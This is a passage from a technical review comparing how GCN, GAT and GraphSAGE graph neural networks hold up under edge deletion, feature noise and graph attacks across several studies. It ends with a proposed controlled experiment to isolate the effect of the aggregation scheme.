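| Targeted deletion | 80.9–84.6 | 72.7–79.7 |

On the graphs with the strongest communities, targeted deletion lowered the GCN's score by 79%, from 0.88 to 0.18. Random deletion had little effect on the score until the deletion rate reached 30% to 50%, after which the score collapsed.

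GraphSAGE lost less than GAT in all four tests, but the gap under random deletion was only about five percentage points. On the graphs with the strongest communities, GAT started with an average score of 0.685 and GraphSAGE with 0.72. If each model's loss were at the midpoint of its range, GAT would end at about 0.14 and GraphSAGE at about 0.18, so both would have lost most of the communities.

The gap almost disappears under another measure in the same paper, the average drop in score from one level of damage to the next. For random deletion, this is 6.02% for GAT, 5.97% for GraphSAGE and 8.18% for the GCN. The measure favours models that start with a low score, because their scores have less room to fall at each step.

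The gap was larger on real citation networks. On Cora, targeted deletion lowered GraphSAGE from 0.80 to 0.28, the GCN from 0.81 to 0.24 and GAT from 0.79 to 0.15. Averaged over Cora, CiteSeer and PubMed, GraphSAGE lost 56%, the GCN 65% and GAT 74%. But under wide feature noise GraphSAGE lost the most, 23%, while the other two lost about 14% each.

Scores this low are also a poor measure of how much information a model retains. Putting every node in a single group gives an ECS of at least one divided by the number of true groups, which is 0.33 for PubMed's three classes. GAT scored 0.24 on PubMed under targeted deletion, lower than if it had put every paper in one group.

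### Did sampling make GraphSAGE more robust?

Goel and colleagues suggest that GraphSAGE did better because it samples neighbours at random, so it learns not to depend on any particular one. *A Comparative Study on Robust Graph Neural Networks to Structural Noises* (2021) had already listed GraphSAGE among the methods that use sampling to improve robustness. But Goel and colleagues did not compare GraphSAGE with and without sampling, so their results can't show that sampling was the cause.

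The GraphSAGE model may not have sampled neighbours at all. The paper specifies two layers of 128 units and a mean aggregator, but no number of neighbours to sample. In common software libraries, a GraphSAGE layer averages over all neighbours unless the user adds a separate sampling step, and a graph of 1,000 nodes is small enough not to need one. Even if the model had sampled 25 neighbours, as Hamilton and colleagues did in their first layer, it would have included every neighbour of a typical node.

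The models also differed in hidden-layer size, with 128 units in GraphSAGE, 64 in GAT and 32 in the GCN. GraphSAGE also keeps a node's own vector separate from its neighbours' mean, which could help when neighbours disappear.

This could matter a lot, because removing all the edges of 70% of nodes would leave only about 9% of the edges in the graph. Most nodes would have no neighbours, so the test would mainly measure how well each model classifies a node from its own features. But the paper also says that the graph stayed connected after each deletion, which is impossible if some nodes have no edges. The actual damage may therefore have been milder.

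One comparison in the paper suggests that the aggregation scheme may matter less than how a model is trained. DMoN combines neighbours with a single GCN layer and is trained, without labels, to find groups with more internal edges than chance would produce. Under targeted deletion, its score fell from 0.80 to 0.43, a loss of 46%, compared with 79% for the GCN. The two models also differ in depth and width, but they share an aggregation scheme, and the gap between them is several times as large as the gap between GAT and GraphSAGE on the synthetic graphs.

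Attacks reversed the ranking again. Goel and colleagues tested Nettack and Metattack, an attack that changes the graph to spoil training. Both can add edges as well as remove them. With strong communities, the losses in ECS were:

| Model | Nettack | Metattack |
|---|---|---|
| GAT | 0.20 | 0.15 |
| GCN | 0.27 | 0.22 |
| GraphSAGE | 0.29 | 0.24 |

GAT also lost less than GraphSAGE under Nettack on a second family of synthetic graphs (0.14 versus 0.27). This would make sense if GAT gave false neighbours little weight but relied heavily on a few true ones, which would make it more robust to added edges than to deleted ones. The paper doesn't report attention weights, so this explanation is also untested.

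### Lost communities or a head that no longer fits?

Goel and colleagues used predicted classes as the groups they scored for GCN, GAT and GraphSAGE, so a low ECS could come from the classifier head even if the embeddings still separate the communities. This could happen when features shift.

Suppose noise adds the same vector $m$ to every node's features. The weights in a mean or in GAT's attention add up to one. As long as they stay the same, the aggregate of every node also moves by exactly $m$:

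$$\sum_u\alpha_{vu}(x_u+m)=\sum_u\alpha_{vu}x_u+m$$

In GAT, the shift also adds the same amount to the scores of all of a node's neighbours before the LeakyReLU. If those scores are all positive or all negative and stay that way, the differences between them don't change, so the weights don't either. Otherwise, the weights can change, because LeakyReLU is flatter below zero. If the weights stay the same at every node, all nodes shift by the same vector, and the distances between them don't change.

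A head trained on the original positions could still put most nodes in the wrong class. The text-extraction error that added the word "query" to every paper caused the same problem, and refitting the probe restored every label. Some of the damage to the embeddings was probably real, because the nonlinear step after each layer can change distances and the noise was partly random. Clustering the shifted embeddings from scratch would show how much of the damage was real.

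The calculation also raises the question of whether GAT's 78% average loss under feature shifts comes from disrupted attention patterns, as the paper says. In the first layer, the shared part of the shift can disrupt attention only at nodes whose scores have different signs or change sign, and we can't tell how common such nodes were without the attention weights.

### Do other edge-deletion tests agree?

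In 2026, Hassan and Arifuzzaman, in *Learning on Incomplete Graphs*, deleted edges from Cora, CiteSeer and PubMed and got the opposite ranking. They thinned each graph in seven ways at eleven levels, from no deletion to complete deletion, and trained a GCN, a GAT and a GraphSAGE model on each version. That makes 693 combinations, with five seeds each. Where at least half the edges were gone, the models kept the following shares of their original accuracy:

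| Model | Accuracy kept (%) |
|---|---|
| GCN | 84.5 |
| GAT | 84.2 |
| GraphSAGE | 80.3 |

Hassan and Arifuzzaman write that GraphSAGE's sampling may make it more sensitive to changes in a node's neighbourhood, whereas another study attributes GraphSAGE's robustness to sampling. Neither study tested the effect of sampling, and the settings Hassan and Arifuzzaman report also don't include a sample size.

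Retraining may explain part of the disagreement, because it lets each model adapt to the missing edges. Goel and colleagues say they changed features at test time, but they don't make clear whether they retrained after deleting edges. The studies also measure different outcomes, and a few wrong labels can lower ECS more than accuracy. Width is a less likely explanation for GraphSAGE's poor result in the 2026 benchmark, because GraphSAGE and the GCN both had 16 hidden units.

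The averages in that benchmark include graphs with no edges, where differences between models can't come from how they combine neighbours because every model has only the node's own features to use. Which edges were kept also mattered more than which model was used. Averaged over all models and levels of edge removal, accuracy retention was 94.6% when each node kept the neighbours with the most similar features and 82.7% when only the densely connected core of the graph kept its edges. However, the methods removed different numbers of edges, and the gap narrowed from about 12 points to 7 among graphs that had lost at least 70% of their edges.

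In their GRL-Safety benchmark, Guo and colleagues froze the models before damaging the graph instead of retraining them afterwards. The GCN, GAT and GraphSAGE models each had two layers of 768 units, with the same learning rate and dropout. After half the edges of WikiCS were deleted, the GCN was 76.9% accurate, GAT 76.6% and GraphSAGE 76.0%. These gaps are about as large as the variation between seeds, so no architecture was clearly more accurate than the others.

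Another test in GRL-Safety examined nodes that have few neighbours to begin with. Guo and colleagues trained models on the best-connected 60% of nodes and tested them on the least-connected 20%.

| Dataset | GCN accuracy (%) | GAT accuracy (%) | GraphSAGE accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| PubMed | 85.8 | 84.3 | 88.2 |
| WikiCS | 68.4 | 72.2 | 76.2 |

GraphSAGE did best on both graphs. This fits the idea that its separate path for a node's own vector helps when neighbours are scarce. But these nodes always had few neighbours, and a node that has just lost most of its neighbours may behave differently.

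### Damaged features

GraphSAGE's separate path for a node's own features could be a disadvantage when the features are noisy. A plain mean over a node and four neighbours reduces the standard deviation of independent noise to about 45% of its original value, because the errors partly cancel. GraphSAGE also averages the neighbours' noise, but it passes on the node's own noise in full.

GRL-Safety has a result consistent with this. Under the strongest feature noise, which had twice the spread of the features, accuracy on PubMed was 77.4% for the GCN, 77.2% for GAT and 74.2% for GraphSAGE. The three-point gap is larger than one would expect from the variation between seeds. However, these accuracies were measured with the noise added, so GraphSAGE may have been less accurate on the clean graph too.

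Papalamprou and Terzis, in *Graph neural networks for credit default prediction* (2026), also found an advantage for attention. They linked each borrower to those with the most similar finances and demographics, and trained GraphSAGE and GAT to predict defaults. They then altered the features with two gradient-based attacks, one taking a single step and the other many small steps. GAT kept a larger share of its predictive power than GraphSAGE did.

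This kind of attack uses gradients to find the most harmful changes. If attention weights are close to 0 or 1, their gradients are small, and the attack may miss harmful changes. A fairer comparison would also use attacks adapted to each architecture. Training on attacked examples made the models more stable without making them worse on clean data, so how a model is trained can also affect the comparison.

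Vatter, Rochau and colleagues (2025), in *To What Extent Does Quality Matter?*, reached the opposite conclusion about attention. They used 12 datasets, from Cora to a network of 2.4 million products, to test GCN, GAT, GATv2, GraphSAGE, GIN and a gated GNN, which learns how much of a node's old vector to keep. They altered between 0% and 100% of the training features by up to 20% of their value and left the test nodes unchanged. Accuracy usually fell faster for the attention-based GAT and GATv2 than for GCN, GraphSAGE and GIN.

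All six architectures sampled ten neighbours, so sampling alone can't explain why GraphSAGE did better than GAT. GAT's inability to rank neighbours differently for different nodes can't explain it either, because GATv2 doesn't have this limitation and did no better.

The result may reflect wrong training labels rather than noisy features, because Vatter and colleagues also replaced the same share of training labels with random classes. In a separate test with the GCN, they varied the size of the feature changes from 0% to 100%, and accuracy hardly changed. At 0% the features are intact and only the labels are wrong, so wrong labels must have caused most of the damage, at least for the GCN. Attention models may have done worse because they are more flexible and fit the wrong labels more closely, or because training stopped after only 20 passes through the data. Neither explanation concerns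 how a trained model responds to noisy features.

### How stable are the attention weights?

People sometimes read GAT's attention weights as an explanation of which neighbours mattered. Hu, Huang and colleagues (2024) show in *Faithful Interpretation for Graph Neural Networks* that this explanation can change easily. In their example, adding a few edges and one new node changed both a node's predicted class and which neighbours received the most attention.

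They measure such changes by top-$k$ overlap, the share of the $k$ most heavily weighted neighbours that stay the same:

$$V_k=\frac{|T_k\cap T'_k|}{k}$$

$T_k$ and $T'_k$ are the sets of the $k$ highest-weighted neighbours before and after the change.

Suppose a node's attention weights are 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and a new neighbour gets the same score as the highest-ranked one. The softmax divides every old weight by 1.5, giving 0.33, 0.20 and 0.13, and the new neighbour gets 0.33. The new neighbour displaces the one in second place, so the top-2 overlap falls to 1/2. The old neighbours stay in the same order relative to each other, which is always true in the first layer when the features don't change. In later layers their order can change, because the added edge may have altered their vectors.

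Attention weights can change without changing the embedding, for example when a new neighbour's vector equals the old weighted average. The embedding can also change while the ranking of neighbours by attention weight stays the same. Hu and colleagues point out that weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 have the same order as 0.9, 0.051 and 0.049. If the three neighbours have the values 1, 1 and 11, switching to the second set of weights moves the aggregate from 3.0 to about 1.5, although the top-$k$ overlap is 1 for every $k$.

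For this reason, Hu and colleagues propose training a replacement for the attention weights that should keep the same top neighbours as the original and produce similar predictions. Both the top neighbours and the predictions should also remain stable when noise changes the weights. The training objective doesn't directly limit how far embeddings move.

### The results side by side

The table lists the architecture that held up best in each test.

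| Study | Damage | Outcome measured | Held up best | Compared embeddings? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goel and colleagues, synthetic graphs | Edge deletion | ECS | GraphSAGE, ahead of GAT | No |
| Goel and colleagues, citation networks | Targeted deletion | ECS | GraphSAGE | No |
| Goel and colleagues, citation networks | Wide feature noise | ECS | GAT and GCN | No |
| Goel and colleagues, synthetic graphs | Nettack and Metattack | ECS | GAT | No |
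| Hassan and Arifuzzaman | Edge deletion before training | Accuracy | GCN and GAT | No |
| Guo and colleagues, WikiCS | Edge deletion, frozen models | Accuracy | No clear winner | No |
| Guo and colleagues, PubMed | Feature noise, frozen models | Accuracy | GCN and GAT | No |
| Papalamprou and Terzis | Attacks on features | Predictive power | GAT, ahead of GraphSAGE | No |
| Vatter and colleagues | Altered training features and labels | Accuracy | GCN, GraphSAGE and GIN | No |
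| Hu and colleagues | Added edges and nodes | Attention ranks, predictions | Tested attention only | Attention weights only |

The rows for Goel and colleagues on citation networks and attacks rank only GCN, GAT and GraphSAGE. They leave out DMoN, which often lost less than all three.

Zhang and colleagues did measure drift when they attacked GCNs and GINs, but they did not include GAT or GraphSAGE.

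### How to isolate the aggregation scheme

GCN, GAT and GraphSAGE differ in more than the weights they give to neighbours, so comparing them as packages can't show which part matters. A better experiment would give every model the same layer:

$$h_v'=\sigma\Big(W_1h_v+W_2\sum_{u\in\mathcal S(v)}\alpha_{vu}h_u\Big)$$

The experimenter would then change one part at a time:

| Part | Options |
|---|---|
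| Weights $\alpha_{vu}$ | Equal weights that add up to one (mean), all equal to 1 (sum), or learned attention |
| Neighbours $\mathcal S(v)$ during training | All, or a random sample of ten |
| The node's own vector | Separate path through $W_1$, or blended in with the neighbours |

This makes 12 combinations. With ten seeds each, the experiment needs 120 trained models, all with the same depth, width, dropout and tuning effort. Each frozen model would embed the same clean and damaged graphs twice, once with all neighbours and once with a sample. Comparing the two would separate the effect of sampling during training from its effect when the model computes embeddings.

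Sampling makes a difference only if the graph is dense enough, so Amazon Computers would be a better choice than Cora. Random deletion, random addition and feature noise need separate tests, since existing results suggest that the ranking of aggregation schemes depends on the type of perturbation.

If sampling neighbours during training makes embeddings more robust, the embeddings of models trained with it should drift less than those of otherwise identical models trained without it, even when both compute the embeddings from all neighbours. If GraphSAGE's advantage instead comes from processing the node's own vector separately, mixing that vector with the neighbours' vectors should remove the advantage, whether or not the model samples.

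For each model, the experiment should record relative drift per node, neighbour overlap, and accuracy with both the original head and a refitted one.

For attention, it would also help to separate the movement of the neighbours' vectors from the change in their weights. When features change but edges don't, the shift in a node's aggregate is

$$\sum_u\hat\alpha_{vu}\hat h_u-\sum_u\alpha_{vu}h_u=\underbrace{\sum_u\alpha_{vu}(\hat h_u-h_u)}_{\text{neighbours moved}}+\underbrace{\sum_u(\hat\alpha_{vu}-\alpha_{vu})\hat h_u}_{\text{attention moved}}$$

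where the hats mark values after the damage. Suppose two neighbours have the values 1 and 3 and equal weights, so the aggregate is 2. Noise raises the 3 to 5, and the weights become 0.2 and 0.8. The aggregate is now 4.2. Of the shift of 2.2, the neighbour's movement accounts for 1 and the change in attention for 1.2. A plain mean would have moved by only 1, so attention more than doubled the effect of the noise. If the weights had changed to 0.8 and 0.2 instead, the aggregate would have been 1.8, and attention would have cancelled most of it.
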